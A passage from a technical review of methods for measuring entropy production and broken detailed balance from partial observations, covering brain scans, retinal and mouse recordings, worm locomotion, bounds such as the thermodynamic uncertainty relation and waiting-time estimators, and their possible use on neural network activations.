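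The formula must also be corrected for unequal noise. The springs in the two-bead simulation are symmetric, so the uncorrected formula would give zero, even though the temperature difference drives a current. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its noise strength makes the noise equal. With one bead five times as hot as the other, the corrected formula gives 0.8 nats per relaxation time of a spring. If a researcher applied the formula to a few features of a neural network, the "noise" would include everything those features leave out, and the researcher would have to estimate its strength before trusting the result.

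### Human brains at rest and during tasks

Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 590 healthy adults at rest and during seven tasks, which ranged from moving parts of the body to judging social situations. fMRI tracks neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen levels. The data covered 100 regions of the cortex, measured every 0.72 seconds. The researchers kept the first 176 measurements from each person in each condition, which gave about two minutes of data per person and about 104,000 measurements per condition.

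They first made a box map whose coordinates were the two combinations of regions that captured the most variation, a little over 30% of the total. The currents were weak at rest. They were nearly ten times as strong during a card-guessing game played for money, and they formed a distinct loop. Shuffling the order of the measurements removed the currents, as expected.

To quantify the effect, Lynn and colleagues sorted the measurements into eight clusters of similar brain states and counted transitions between clusters. More clusters would in principle give a better bound, but eight was the largest number for which every possible transition occurred at least once in every condition. Entropy production exceeded the level expected from finite data in all eight conditions. It was lowest at rest and highest in the movement task, at 20 times the resting value.

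Across conditions, entropy production rose with how often people had to respond, by 0.07 ± 0.03 bits per response. Much of the difference between tasks may therefore come from pressing buttons and moving limbs. To control for this, the researchers compared easy and hard versions of a memory task with the same response rate. In the hard version, people compared each item with the one shown two steps before. Entropy production was twice as high in the hard version, a difference of about 0.02 bits per second. At that rate, the hard version yields one extra bit of evidence about the direction of time for about every 50 seconds of scanning.

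Individual differences were much weaker. People who made more errors in the memory task tended to have higher entropy production, but the correlation was 0.141, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. There was so little data per person that this analysis could use only three clusters.

The ranking of the tasks seems more reliable than the values. It stayed about the same with other numbers of clusters, and neither head movement nor the variance of the signal explained the differences. It also held when Lynn and colleagues let each transition depend on up to five earlier states. This last check is weaker than it sounds because eight clusters allow 262,144 sequences of six states, more than twice the number of measurements in a condition, and the calculation ignores any sequence whose reverse never appeared.

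Blood flow is a more serious concern. The blood's response lags neural activity by seconds, and Lynn and colleagues' checks on head movement and variance do not address this delay. A linear response that was identical in every region would leave reversible Gaussian activity reversible. But if blood in one region responds a second later than blood in another, simultaneous neural activity will look as though one region always leads. A fixed lag would also be present at rest, so it can't by itself explain a twentyfold rise, but it could contribute because its effect is larger when a task makes many regions rise and fall together. The two versions of the memory task make a better comparison because they are so similar. The processing also removed fluctuations faster than about one cycle every 12 seconds, so the test did not cover quicker computation.

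The timing of the tasks could also create an asymmetry, because instructions come before responses and every participant goes through events in an order the experimenter chose. Lynn and colleagues tested for stationarity by checking that the flow into each box matched the flow out. But in an unbroken recording, the number of entries into a box can never differ from the number of exits by more than one. The check therefore compares only where the scans started with where they ended, and it would miss a schedule that pushed every brain round the same cycle.

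### Separating the response from the stimulus

Experiments on the retina separate the two more cleanly, because the experimenter controls what the retina sees. In *Decomposing the local arrow of time in interacting systems*, Lynn, Holmes and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings of 53 neurons in a salamander retina as it responded to different movies. Some showed natural scenes. Viewers can easily tell whether such scenes are running forwards or backwards, as *Emergence of local irreversibility in complex interacting systems* (2022) points out. Another movie showed a bar in Brownian motion, which has the same statistics in both directions.

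The neurons' activity was irreversible in both cases, as one would expect of cells that respond to past light but not to future light. Like the meter attached to the Geiger counter, a retina can turn a reversible input into an irreversible output merely because it has a memory.

A single neuron that switches between active and silent can't show irreversibility in individual transitions, because in a stationary record it switches on as often as it switches off. In groups of up to five neurons, pairwise dynamics accounted for 66–74% of the irreversibility with both the natural and the Brownian movies. Lynn, Holmes and colleagues note that the asymmetry need not come from direct connections between the neurons, and two cells that respond to the same light at different speeds could produce it.

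A retina relays signals and pursues no goal, yet its activity breaks detailed balance even when its input does not. If a neural network responded irreversibly to reversible inputs, researchers could rule out the inputs as the source of the irreversibility, but ordinary processing with memory would still be enough to explain it.

A newer study holds the stimulus constant and varies the task. In *Inferring entropy production in many-body systems using nonequilibrium maximum entropy*, Aguilera, Ito and Kolchinsky (2025) analyzed spikes recorded from individual neurons in the visual areas of 81 mice, over 103 sessions. In one condition, the mice had to detect changes in a series of images. In another, they saw the same images again with no task. In a third, they saw simple test patterns and flashes. The researchers divided time into 10-millisecond bins and applied an estimator designed for large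 populations of neurons.

Entropy production was highest during the active task, even after it was divided by the expected number of spikes to allow for busier neurons. Slow blood flow can't explain the result, because spikes are electrical, and neither can the stimuli, because the active and replayed images were the same. The difference must come from the mouse's state or behaviour. It could reflect decision-making, but a mouse with a task is also likely to be more alert and to move differently.

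The design would carry over well to AI. Researchers could give a network the same inputs in two conditions, one in which it has to act on them and one in which it does not, and compare the irreversibility of the same features. A language model has no heartbeat or muscle activity to confound the comparison. The instructions for the two conditions would still have to match in length and form, because differences between them could also affect irreversibility.

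### What the currents reveal about the computation

Several groups have linked irreversibility to mental effort or alertness. *The arrow of time of brain signals in cognition* reports that brain signals become less reversible during tasks, and interprets this as an increase in asymmetric interactions between regions. It contrasts this with earlier findings that the variability of brain states falls during tasks. *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles* cites work that connects broken detailed balance with the level of consciousness. It also finds that the effect increases with age and is stronger on longer timescales. It cautions that nobody yet knows how the various methods are related.

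Sekizawa, Ito and Oizumi (2023), in *Decomposing Thermodynamic Dissipation of Linear Langevin Systems via Oscillatory Modes*, show that in a linear model, the entropy production that sustains a stationary current is a sum of positive contributions from oscillations of different frequencies. They applied this decomposition to neural recordings from awake and anaesthetised subjects. Theta waves (roughly four to eight cycles per second) and faster rhythms contributed less under anaesthesia than in the waking state, while the slower delta waves contributed more.

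Entropy production grows with the square of a wave's amplitude as well as the square of its frequency, so a slow wave can contribute a lot if it is large. A wave at two cycles per second contributes as much as one at six if its squared amplitude, relative to the noise, is nine times as large. The large, slow waves of an unconscious brain can be strongly irreversible, so high total entropy production doesn't guarantee that the brain is thinking hard. *Koopman Mode Decomposition of Thermodynamic Dissipation in Nonlinear Langevin Dynamics* (Sekizawa, 2025) extends the decomposition to nonlinear oscillations and demonstrates it on a noisy mathematical model of a nerve cell, which would allow a similar analysis where the linear formula fails.

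Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues also simulated a network of 100 two-state units whose influences on one another were random and unequal. The network had no task and no large-scale structure. Its currents were weak when noise was high, and clear loops appeared as the researchers turned the noise down. They offered this as an explanation of how small asymmetries between parts of the brain could add up to large currents. The simulation is also a further reason for caution, because it shows that a network can go from nearly reversible to strongly irreversible with no change in its wiring and without computing anything useful.

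The pattern of currents is more informative than the total. In five of the tasks, all of which used visual stimuli, the strongest currents in the brain scans ran between states with high activity in visual areas. Those currents were weak in the language task, in which people only heard the stimuli. In the movement task, a state involving the brain's attention system linked otherwise separate parts of the pattern. To interpret these patterns, though, Lynn and colleagues had to match each cluster to brain systems whose functions earlier research had identified. Nobody has identified the corresponding functions for a network's uninterpreted activations, and the irreversibility test was supposed to make that easier.

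A current also has a direction, but the entropy production is the same 2w²/a for clockwise and anticlockwise turning at the same speed. Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, show why direction matters in the roundworm *C. elegans*. They split the motion of the worm's posture into a part that pulls it towards its usual shapes and a part that carries it round them. The first can be estimated from how often each shape occurs, but the second requires the order of the frames. The worm's bending modes oscillate whether it crawls forwards or backwards, but with opposite phase, so the circulation reverses.

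The model fits separate dynamics to each type of movement and links them to the activity of 12 neurons known to help control crawling. Pooling the two directions of crawling could have cancelled their currents if both directions were equally common. Cohen and Dunkel could separate the currents and interpret each one because the recordings included video of the worm's body as well as its neural activity.

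## Lower bounds on entropy production from partial observations

The currents measured in cilia, brains and worms come from the part of each system that researchers could see. The whole system may be far more irreversible, and physicists have derived several inequalities that set a lower bound on its entropy production. *Universal bounds on entropy production from fluctuating coarse-grained trajectories* (Seifert, 2025) reviews these inequalities and notes that they all assume an underlying Markov process, which nobody needs to observe directly. The versions below also assume that the system is in a stationary state and that every possible jump can also happen in reverse. They hold for exact averages and probabilities, which the examples assume the observer knows.

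The exact hidden states of a transformer have infinite entropy production along the token axis, so any finite lower bound is true but uninformative. The bounds are more useful for processes with finite entropy production, such as recurrent networks with built-in noise, agents whose states recur, and noisy models that researchers fit to activations.

### The path-divergence bound

The most thorough approach applies the definition of entropy production to the observed record, which consists of the sequence of visible labels and how long each one lasts. It compares the probability of a record with the probability of its reversal. By the data-processing inequality, the result can't exceed the entropy production of the whole system. The two are equal when the hidden details add no evidence about the direction of time.

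Ehrich proves that the bound is exact for a network with a single loop if two neighbouring states are visible and all the others share one label. On a ring of 100 states where the observer can identify only states 1 and 2, every clockwise turn appears as 1, 2, elsewhere, 1, and every anticlockwise turn as 1, elsewhere, 2, 1. The relative frequency of the two patterns gives the affinity of the whole loop, including the 98 states that the observer can't tell apart. If only state 1 were identifiable, the bound would be zero, as it was for the three-state ring with B and C merged.

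Long sequences are hard to analyse, so researchers often count only transitions between pairs of labels, as Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues did with their eight clusters of brain states. This treats the labels as a Markov chain and also gives a lower bound. However, the bound ignores information in longer sequences and waiting times, and is zero whenever there is no net current between labels.

### The thermodynamic uncertainty relation

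A cheaper bound needs only two numbers. Choose a running count that goes up when a certain transition occurs and down by the same amount when its reverse occurs. If J is the count's average growth per unit time and V is the rate at which its variance grows, then

σ ≥ 2J² / V.

This is the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, which *Certifying Hidden Dissipation from Observed Current Fluctuations* (Roman, 2026) states for continuous-time Markov chains. It means a current can be steady only if the process is irreversible enough. A count that drifts upwards with little variation is good evidence of the direction of time, because in reverse it would drift downwards just as reliably.

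On the three-state ring, let the count be clockwise minus anticlockwise jumps. Clockwise jumps occur independently at rate p and anticlockwise jumps at rate q, so J = p − q and V = p + q. The bound is therefore

2(p − q)² / (p + q).

For p = 2 and q = 1, the bound is 0.667 nats per unit time and the true value is 0.693. For p = 10 and q = 1, the bound is 14.7 and the true value is 20.7. The bound is close to the true value when the two rates are similar and falls further below it as the process becomes more one-sided. As q approaches zero with p fixed at 2, the bound approaches 4 while the true value grows without limit.

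The observer doesn't need to see every jump. Suppose only jumps between A and B are visible. Over a long time, the net count across that link is a third of the net count around the ring, to within one jump. J is therefore a third as large and V a ninth as large, so the bound is unchanged.

The count must depend on the direction of the jumps, though. *Thermodynamic cost for precision of general counting observables* (2023) considers a two-state system at equilibrium whose jumps, counted regardless of direction, form a Poisson process. The entropy production is zero, but applying the uncertainty relation to this count would give a lower bound of 2 nats per jump. A researcher therefore can't apply the relation to the number of times a network feature becomes active, because that number is the same in a recording and its reversal.

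### Why discrete steps need a different formula

The relation can also fail when time advances in fixed steps. Suppose the ring makes exactly one jump per step, clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. The average current is J = 0.8 and the variance grows by V = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 per step. The formula then gives a lower bound of 3.56 nats per step, about twice the true entropy production of 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats.

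The difference comes from the timing of the jumps. In continuous time, the number of jumps in a given period is random, which adds to the variance of the count. With one jump per step, the number is fixed, so V is smaller and the ratio is too large.

We can derive a valid version by changing the clock. Keep the same transition probabilities, but let the steps happen at random moments, once per unit time on average. The result is a continuous-time Markov chain, so the original relation applies to it. Its mean current and entropy production per unit time equal the old values per step, but the random number of steps adds J² to the variance rate. Therefore, in discrete time,

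σ ≥ 2J² / (V + J²)

per step. In the example this gives 1.28, safely below 1.76. The corrected bound can never exceed 2 nats per step, so it is weak for strongly one-way processes, but it always holds under the stated assumptions.

Tokens and layers are both discrete. The corrected formula applies to merged activations recorded once per token. Neither formula applies directly across layers, because there is no stationary state. The path-divergence bound needs no correction for discrete steps, because it is defined the same way in discrete and continuous time.

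Using the wrong formula would exaggerate the irreversibility of a process that already has some, by about elevenfold when the clockwise probability is 0.99. It would not make a reversible process look irreversible, because every directed count has zero average growth under detailed balance. The exaggeration could still lead to a false detection, because a researcher looking for hidden driving would compare the measured irreversibility with what the readable features can produce on their own.

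### What an observer can learn from one link

The uncertainty relation is one of several ways to use a view of a single link, and the others require different information. Bisker, Polettini and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Bounds on Entropy Production Inferred from Partial Information*, compare two of them. The passive bound is the visible link's own term in the sum for total entropy production,

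[J(1→2) − J(2→1)] × ln [J(1→2) / J(2→1)],

where J(1→2) is the frequency of jumps from state 1 to state 2. The observer needs only these two frequencies. The bound is exact if no other link carries a current, but on a loop every link carries the same one, and the passive bound counts only one of them.

The informed bound requires an experiment in which the observer adjusts the rates on the visible link, without affecting any hidden rates, until the net current across it stops. The ratio of the two states' probabilities at this stalling point measures how strongly the hidden part drives transitions across the link. Bisker and colleagues prove that using the stalled probabilities in the logarithm, together with the original rates and current, gives a bound that is at least as large as the passive one and exact for a single loop.

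The informed bound requires an intervention that leaves the hidden rates unchanged. AI researchers can intervene in a network much more easily than biophysicists can adjust a molecule, but changing one feature usually changes the input to every later layer. To apply the bound to activations, researchers would have to show that the rest of the dynamics still followed the same rule.

A third method needs no intervention. The observer records jumps across the link in both directions and the waiting times between them. As Ertel and Seifert (2024) explain in *An estimator of entropy production for partially accessible Markov networks*, a jump from A to B shows that the system is now in state B, so what happens next does not depend on anything earlier. The record therefore splits into independent pieces, each running from one visible jump to the next.

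For each pair of successive jumps ℓ and m, let ψ(ℓ→m, t) be the probability density that m is the next visible jump and comes a time t after ℓ. With ν(ℓ) for the frequency of ℓ and a bar for a jump in the opposite direction, the bound is

σ ≥ sum over ℓ and m of ν(ℓ) ∫ ψ(ℓ→m, t) ln [ψ(ℓ→m, t) / ψ(m̄→ℓ̄, t)] dt.

On the three-state ring, two A→B jumps in a row mean that the process has completed a clockwise turn, and two B→A jumps in a row mean an anticlockwise one. The ratio of their waiting-time densities is (p/q)³ at every waiting time, and the logarithm of this ratio is the loop's affinity. The bound is therefore exact, even though the observer never sees state C.

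| Bound from the A–B link | Information required | p = 2, q = 1 | p = 10, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Frequency of jumps each way | 0.231 | 6.91 |
| Uncertainty relation | Mean and variance rate of the net count | 0.667 | 14.7 |
| Informed | Jump rates, current and probabilities at stalling | 0.693 | 20.7 |
| Transition waiting times | Order and timing of jumps each way | 0.693 | 20.7 |

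Waiting times do at least as well as the uncertainty relation on the same link in the ring, but not in every network. Physicists had conjectured that they always would, and Gu (2026), in *Counterexamples to the conjectured ordering*, disproved this with four-state networks in which the uncertainty relation gives the larger bound. An observer who can calculate both bounds should use the larger one, since both are valid.

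All the waiting-time results so far require the observer to know which transition occurred. Ertel and Seifert show that if several transitions look the same, the formula above is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because a visible event no longer determines the state, and they derive a different estimator for this case. Harunari (2024), in *Uncovering nonequilibrium from unresolved events*, also warns that treating such events as if they reset the system's memory can overestimate entropy production. Harunari's simplest alternative uses only how often each event and its reverse occur, in the same form as the passive bound, and remains valid when many transitions share a label. This bound is still exact for the ring if the three clockwise jumps look identical to each other and so do the three anticlockwise jumps.

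Transitions in neural networks will usually be indistinguishable. "The French-language feature became active" is compatible with an enormous number of changes in the other activations, so it falls far short of determining the network's state. Event frequencies are safer to use, but the bound is zero for a single feature, as it is for a single neuron. Useful events would have to involve several features, such as a change from one pattern to another and the reverse change.

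### Finding hidden driving when the visible current is zero

Both single-link partial bounds and the bound from the uncertainty relation are zero when the visible current is zero, but the timing of jumps can still reveal the direction of time. *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents* (Martínez, Bisker and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a four-state network. The observer can identify states 1 and 2 but sees states 3 and 4 as a single hidden state, H. An adjustable force favours jumps from one visible state to the other.

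At one value of the force, jumps from 1 to 2 are as frequent as jumps from 2 to 1. Since probability can't accumulate anywhere, the currents between H and the two visible states are also zero, so an observer who only counts transitions would find them balanced. But the system tends to spend a different length of time in H when it passes through H from 1 to 2 than when it passes through from 2 to 1. Reversing the record swaps these two waiting-time distributions, so the record is irreversible.

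Martínez and colleagues split the path-divergence bound into a part from the order of the jumps and a part from their timing. At zero current the order contributes nothing, and the timing contributes

(1/τ) × [P(1H2) D(ψ₁₂‖ψ₂₁) + P(2H1) D(ψ₂₁‖ψ₁₂)].

Here τ is the average time per visible jump, P(1H2) is the probability that three successive visible states are 1, H, 2, and ψ₁₂ is the distribution of the time spent in H on the way from 1 to 2. P(2H1) and ψ₂₁ are the same quantities for the passage from 2 to 1. In their network this quantity was positive at zero current, where the passive and informed bounds were both zero.

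Ehrich's four-state network also has two visible and two hidden states, but it moves in fixed steps. Ehrich sets the bias between states 1 and 2 so that there is no net visible current, but the loop from 1 to 4 to 3 and back to 1 is still driven. The step probabilities multiply to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 in that direction and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 in the opposite direction, so the loop's affinity is ln(0.09/0.006) = ln 15, or 2.71. The system completes about one net turn every 16 steps, which gives a true entropy production of 0.165 nats per step.

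The observer sees this loop only through passages between states 1 and 2 that go through H. Over all durations, these passages are equally frequent in both directions. Among passages with a single step in H, however, those from 2 to 1 are 3.5 times as common as those from 1 to 2. Among passages with two steps in H, those from 1 to 2 are 1.6 times as common as the reverse. The ratios differ because state 2 connects to H only through state 3, which has a direct exit to state 1, while from state 1 the system usually enters state 4 and must go through state 3 to reach state 2.

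The bound is the sum, over all durations, of the difference between the two frequencies multiplied by the logarithm of their ratio. It comes to 0.010 nats per step, about 6% of the true value. No term is negative, so the sum over just the two shortest durations, 0.009, is also a valid bound. The test detects the hidden loop but is a poor measure of how strongly it is driven.

Martínez and colleagues also applied the method to a model of a molecular motor that uses chemical fuel to move along a track. Their observer sees the motor's position but not whether its internal state is active or passive. At the load where upward and downward steps balance, the distribution of waiting times between two upward steps differs from the distribution between two downward steps. Without chemical driving, the two distributions are the same. A test on a neural network would need an equivalent control, such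 as a twin trained without the planted goal.

### When merging states and reversing time do not commute

The waiting-time method led to a dispute about what an observer may treat as a visible trajectory. Hartich and Godec (2021), in *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"*, built an equilibrium system that one version of the method wrongly classifies as driven. The system is a molecular motor that moves on a grid, and all its rates satisfy detailed balance. The motor takes one jump to move in the y direction but two to move in the x direction, with a hidden state in between.

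While the motor is in the hidden state, the record keeps showing its last visible position. From any position, the next move is equally likely in all four directions. A y move can happen immediately, but an x move takes two jumps, so the waiting time depends on the direction of the next move. The divergences between the two waiting-time distributions are about 0.28 and 0.47. Hartich and Godec add these up to an apparent entropy production of 1.5 per unit time. Including the probabilities of the moves, as the formula requires, gives about 0.375, but the answer should be zero in both cases.

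The error arises because the record assigns time in the hidden state to the last visible position. Suppose the motor moves from position 1 through the hidden state to position 2. The record assigns the hidden time to position 1. If the underlying trajectory runs backwards, the motor enters the hidden state from position 2, so the same time is assigned to position 2. Reversing the finished record instead leaves that time at position 1. The result therefore depends on whether the researcher reverses the trajectory before or after removing the hidden state.

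Let f map a full trajectory X to a visible one, and let Θ reverse time. The data-processing inequality applies to f(X) and f(ΘX), but the observer compares f(X) with Θf(X). The two comparisons are the same only if f(ΘX) = Θf(X). Hartich and Godec call the mismatch kinetic hysteresis. An earlier paper, *Emergent memory and kinetic hysteresis in strongly driven networks* (2020), argues that time reversal has to come before coarse-graining.

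In *Reply*, Bisker, Martínez and colleagues (2022) accepted that the counterexample was essentially correct but denied that it invalidated their results. They had assumed that each visible label is a function of the system's state at the same moment, in which case merging states and reversing time commute. They illustrated this with a smaller equilibrium network in which the passage from B to C runs through a hidden state b. The record is reversible if the observer always counts b as part of B, but irreversible if the observer changes the label only when the system arrives at another visible state.

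The two sides largely agree on the mathematics. The divergence formula correctly measures the record's irreversibility, but this is a lower bound on the system's irreversibility only if the labels meet the condition. The four-state example remains valid because its hidden states have their own label, H, and Hartich and Godec accept the version of the formula it uses. They left open whether the simpler version, in which waiting times don't depend on the previous visible state, could give a signal for any system that meets the condition. Dieball and Godec (2024), in *Perspective*, later argued more broadly that assumptions about coarse-graining are "not a technical detail", because they determine whether the conclusions are sound.

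A researcher could easily repeat this mistake with activations by labeling each token with its active topic feature and carrying the last label forward when none is active. As with the motor's record, this could make a reversible process look driven. Giving the gaps their own label avoids this. Smoothing a feature with a running average of past tokens causes a similar problem.

### Bounds on the affinity of a hidden loop

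A strongly driven loop that rarely completes a cycle can have low entropy production. *Fluctuating Entropy Production on the Coarse-Grained Level* (Degünther, van der Meer and Seifert, 2023) shows how to bound the loop's affinity separately.

The observer needs two visible events, I and J, that each fix the underlying state. For every duration t, the observer compares how likely the system is to go from I to J in that time with how likely it is to make the reverse passage. Let a(t) be the logarithm of the ratio. If nothing drives the hidden part, the ratio is the same for every duration. If a(t) varies, then

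largest hidden affinity ≥ maximum of a(t) − minimum of a(t).

The variation in a(t) is informative because quick and slow passages tend to take different routes. Two routes between the same endpoints form a loop, and the difference between their log ratios is the loop's affinity. The observer sees a mixture of routes at each duration, so the variation can be smaller than the affinity but not larger.

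In Ehrich's network, the log ratio for passages from 2 to 1 and back is 1.27 when the passage spends one step in H and −0.47 when it spends two. The difference implies a hidden affinity of at least 1.73, which is 64% of the true value of 2.71. The same record accounted for only 6% of the entropy production. In a model of a fuel-consuming molecule, Degünther and colleagues inferred an affinity of 3.3, compared with a true value of 4.8, without observing any of the states in the driven loop.

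The method can also help locate the driving. In a nine-state network, Degünther and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.9 on the affinity using only the two end states and the time between them. They then separated out the passages that visited a third visible region. The bound rose to 3.4 for these passages, and a(t) was constant for the rest, which correctly indicated that the driving involved that region.

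If this worked for activations, it could help researchers find features worth investigating. The obstacle is again that the method needs events that fix the hidden state. A feature becoming active in the middle of a long text doesn't fix it, but an agent restarting from a saved checkpoint does, because everything the agent does next depends on a known state and fresh randomness.

### The tightest bound for a known number of hidden states

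The path-divergence bound uses the whole visible record without working out which hidden networks could have produced it. Ehrich's method does this for a given number of hidden states. It finds every Markov chain that reproduces the visible statistics, calculates the entropy production of each and takes the smallest. The result is the highest lower bound that the same data and assumptions can guarantee.

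In a network with two visible and two hidden states, the statistics of passages lasting two and three steps determine the statistics of all longer passages. These statistics still leave two transition probabilities undetermined, so many networks fit the same record perfectly. In Ehrich's tests on 50 random four-state networks, the smallest entropy production among the fits was never below the path-divergence bound, which was never below the bound from transition counts.

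Partial observations apparently set no upper limit on entropy production. A hidden transition can be almost impossible in one direction without changing the visible record, and this can make entropy production arbitrarily high. Partial observations can therefore show that a system is at least somewhat irreversible, but can't rule out that it is much more so.

The method requires knowing the number of hidden states. Ehrich suggests inferring it from the shape of the waiting-time distributions, but warns that the statistics may be too poor and that a larger network of hidden states may produce the same distributions. It is not known whether the method's advantage over the path-divergence bound disappears as the number of possible hidden states grows. Nobody knows how many states would adequately describe the uninterpreted part of a language model, so the path-divergence bound is the safer choice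 there.

### Certifying hidden entropy production from fluctuations

Two papers from 2026 reduce what the observer needs to see. Roman extends the uncertainty relation to several currents at once. If K is the list of mean currents on the visible links and Σ is the matrix that describes how their fluctuations grow together, then

σ ≥ 2 Kᵀ Σ⁺ K,

where Σ⁺ is a generalised inverse of Σ. For a single link this is the original relation.

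Roman's main contribution is to explain when this number contains all the information the fluctuations could provide about unseen links. Stationary currents run in closed loops, so a few currents can determine the rest. A network with E links and N states has E − N + 1 independent loops. If the visible links determine the current around every loop, the formula gives the same value as it would if the whole network were visible. Otherwise, it gives the smallest value consistent with the visible currents.

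The three-state ring has one loop, so one visible link is enough. Roman also adds a correction for the visible links, whose contributions to entropy production the observer can calculate exactly. With p = 2 and q = 1, this raises the one-link bound from 0.667 to 0.675. On a nine-state network with 18 links, the combined bound recovered an average of 93.5% of the entropy production when a third of the links were hidden.

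A model of kinesin, a motor protein that walks along filaments in cells, shows both the value and the limits of the result. The network has six states and two independent loops. At the load where forward and backward steps balance, an observer who sees only the physical steps obtains a bound of zero, although the motor is still consuming fuel. If the observer also sees one chemical transition, both loops become observable and the bound rises to 45.8 nats per second. This is the most the formula could give even with a full view of the network, but it is only 14% of the true entropy production rate of 331.9 nats per second, because the uncertainty relation is weak for strongly driven processes.

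The bound holds even if the observer knows nothing about the hidden network. But the observer must know how many loops the network has to be sure that none has been missed. This is feasible for a protein with a well-studied chemical cycle but not for the uninterpreted activations of a language model. The result also assumes continuous time. For tokens, the same switch to discrete time as before would replace Σ with Σ + KKᵀ.

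### Inference without seeing reverse transitions

Most of these methods compare a visible transition with its reverse, which must also be visible. *Excursion-Resolved Thermodynamic Inference without Observing Reverse Transitions* (Gu, 2026) removes that requirement when the set of states where visible transitions begin is the same as the set where they end. Detectors for 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1 satisfy this condition, even if the observer never detects a transition in the opposite direction.

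Suppose an observer of the three-state ring sees only clockwise jumps. Without anticlockwise jumps, the next visible jump after A→B would always be B→C, so if the observer sees A→B twice in a row, the system must have returned from B to A unseen. At a short time t after A→B, the probability density for the next visible jump to be B→C is about p, the clockwise rate, and for it to be a second A→B is about pqt, where q is the anticlockwise rate. The observer can therefore work out both rates, and from them the full entropy production, without seeing an anticlockwise jump.

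In larger networks, the waiting times determine the rates between the states at the ends of visible transitions. They also determine how often the system leaves one of these states, passes through hidden states and returns at another one after a given time. Gu compares each of these excursions with its reverse to obtain a lower bound on the entropy production. When the detectors also register reverse transitions, this bound is at least as large as the standard waiting-time bound from the same record. In 90 random six-state networks, the share of the entropy production that the bound recovered never fell as Gu extended a one-way cycle of detectors from three states to six, and it reached 100% once at most one state was hidden. It is still unknown whether the new bound always does at least as well as the uncertainty relation.

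The improvement requires a more delicate calculation, in which the observer estimates waiting-time densities at zero delay, takes derivatives and inverts a matrix. In discrete time, the probability that an event occurs at the next step would replace the zero-delay density. The detectors must also identify the start and end state of each transition exactly and detect every occurrence, which readable features of a neural network are unlikely to do.

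Gu's bound can still miss hidden driving. If the system leaves a visible state, goes around a hidden loop and returns to the same visible state, the excursion looks the same in both directions and adds nothing to the bound.

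## Hidden driving that leaves no trace in what is observed

Merging two states of the three-state ring completely hid its driving. Driving can be hidden in a similar way in continuous signals, including the output of a single linear probe, the simplest readout of a neural network.

### A single Gaussian variable always looks reversible

A series is Gaussian if its values at any set of times have a joint normal distribution, which depends only on their means and covariances. If the series is also stationary, its mean is constant and the covariance of two values depends only on the time t between them. The mean and this covariance, called the autocorrelation C(t), therefore determine every other statistic of the series.

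Playing the series backwards changes each delay t to −t. With one variable this makes no difference, because the covariance of two values doesn't depend on their order, so C(−t) = C(t). The reversed series therefore has the same mean, covariances and distribution as the original, and its entropy production is zero. *Inference in non-equilibrium systems from incomplete information* (Lucente, Baldassarri and colleagues, 2022) shows that this holds for any stationary linear system with Gaussian noise, with or without memory and however strongly its hidden variables are driven. *Time to reach the maximum for a stationary stochastic process* (2022) gives a physical example, a self-propelled particle in a spring-like trap. The particle is out of equilibrium, but its position has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time.

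The proof fails for two variables because the covariance between x now and y later can differ from the covariance between y now and x later.

### A visible variable that follows a hidden target

Suppose a visible variable x follows a hidden moving target y:

dx = −a(x − y) dt + √(2D) dW₁

dy = −by dt + √(2D) dW₂

The target wanders around zero, and x is always pulled towards the target's present position. This is a simple case of steering. Since y influences x but x does not influence y, the formula for two linear variables gives

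σ = a² / (a + b).

For a = b = 1 this is 0.5 nats per unit time, and for a = 100 and b = 1 it is about 99. An observer who records only x gets exactly zero in both cases.

A different linear probe would not help. Its output is a weighted sum of activations, so if the activations are jointly Gaussian and stationary, the output is too, and is therefore reversible. Even when individual activations are not Gaussian, a sum of thousands of weakly related ones tends to be approximately Gaussian. Converting the output to a probability would not help either, because applying the same function to every value of a reversible series gives another reversible series. For the same reason, *Detection of time reversibility in time series by ordinal patterns analysis* (2018) warns that a non-Gaussian distribution of values does not prove irreversibility.

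A non-Gaussian process can reveal the steering. If the target jumps between two fixed values, x moves quickly after each jump and slows down as it approaches the new value. In reverse, x would start slowly and speed up, so a long enough record of x alone shows the direction of time. According to *Linear and nonlinear time series analysis of the black hole candidate Cygnus X-1*, any departure from Gaussian noise makes even a linear autoregressive process irreversible. The meter attached to the Geiger counter, which responds linearly to each click, is a counterexample to the 2018 paper's contrary claim that linear systems with non-Gaussian output are reversible.

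Researchers can also lose this information by fitting the wrong model. *Statistical features of systems driven by non-Gaussian processes* (2023) notes that linear models with Gaussian noise sometimes miss a system's nonequilibrium properties, and that suitable non-Gaussian noise can restore them.

### What a second variable adds

If the observer can also record the target y, the full 0.5 nats become visible. For a = b = 1, the covariance between y now and x one time unit later is three times the covariance between x now and y one time unit later.

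A second variable that only follows the same target is much less useful. Suppose b = 1 and two visible variables follow the hidden target at rates 1 and 2, with equal noise. The three variables together produce entropy at 1.83 nats per unit time, but the visible pair shows only 0.027. If both follow at the same rate, the pair shows exactly zero, because neither lags behind the other.

Bi and Calhoun (2026), in *Cross-Spectral Witness for Hidden Nonequilibrium Beyond the Scalar Ceiling*, propose a different statistic for such pairs. They measure coherence, the strength of the correlation between two signals at each frequency, and combine it over all frequencies. If a hidden influence enters each channel at the same point as the channel's own noise, the channels' response speeds cancel out of the coherence, so it stays positive even when both variables respond at the same rate. However, two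 variables that influence each other equally are also coherent, even though they are reversible. Bi and Calhoun therefore treat coherence as evidence of a shared hidden influence, and relate it to entropy production only when the visible variables do not act back on the hidden one. Features in a neural network share so many influences that coherence between two of them would not be surprising.

Observing more variables can never lower the true visible irreversibility. *Inferring entropy production rate from partially observed Langevin dynamics under coarse-graining* (Ghosal and Bisker, 2022) describes earlier work on hair bundles, the motor-driven sensors of the inner ear. An estimate from one variable was typically about a thousand times too low. An estimate from two variables was within a factor of a few of the true value when the bundle was oscillating, but still a thousand times too low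 when the bundle was quiet.

### Signs of driving in a reversible record

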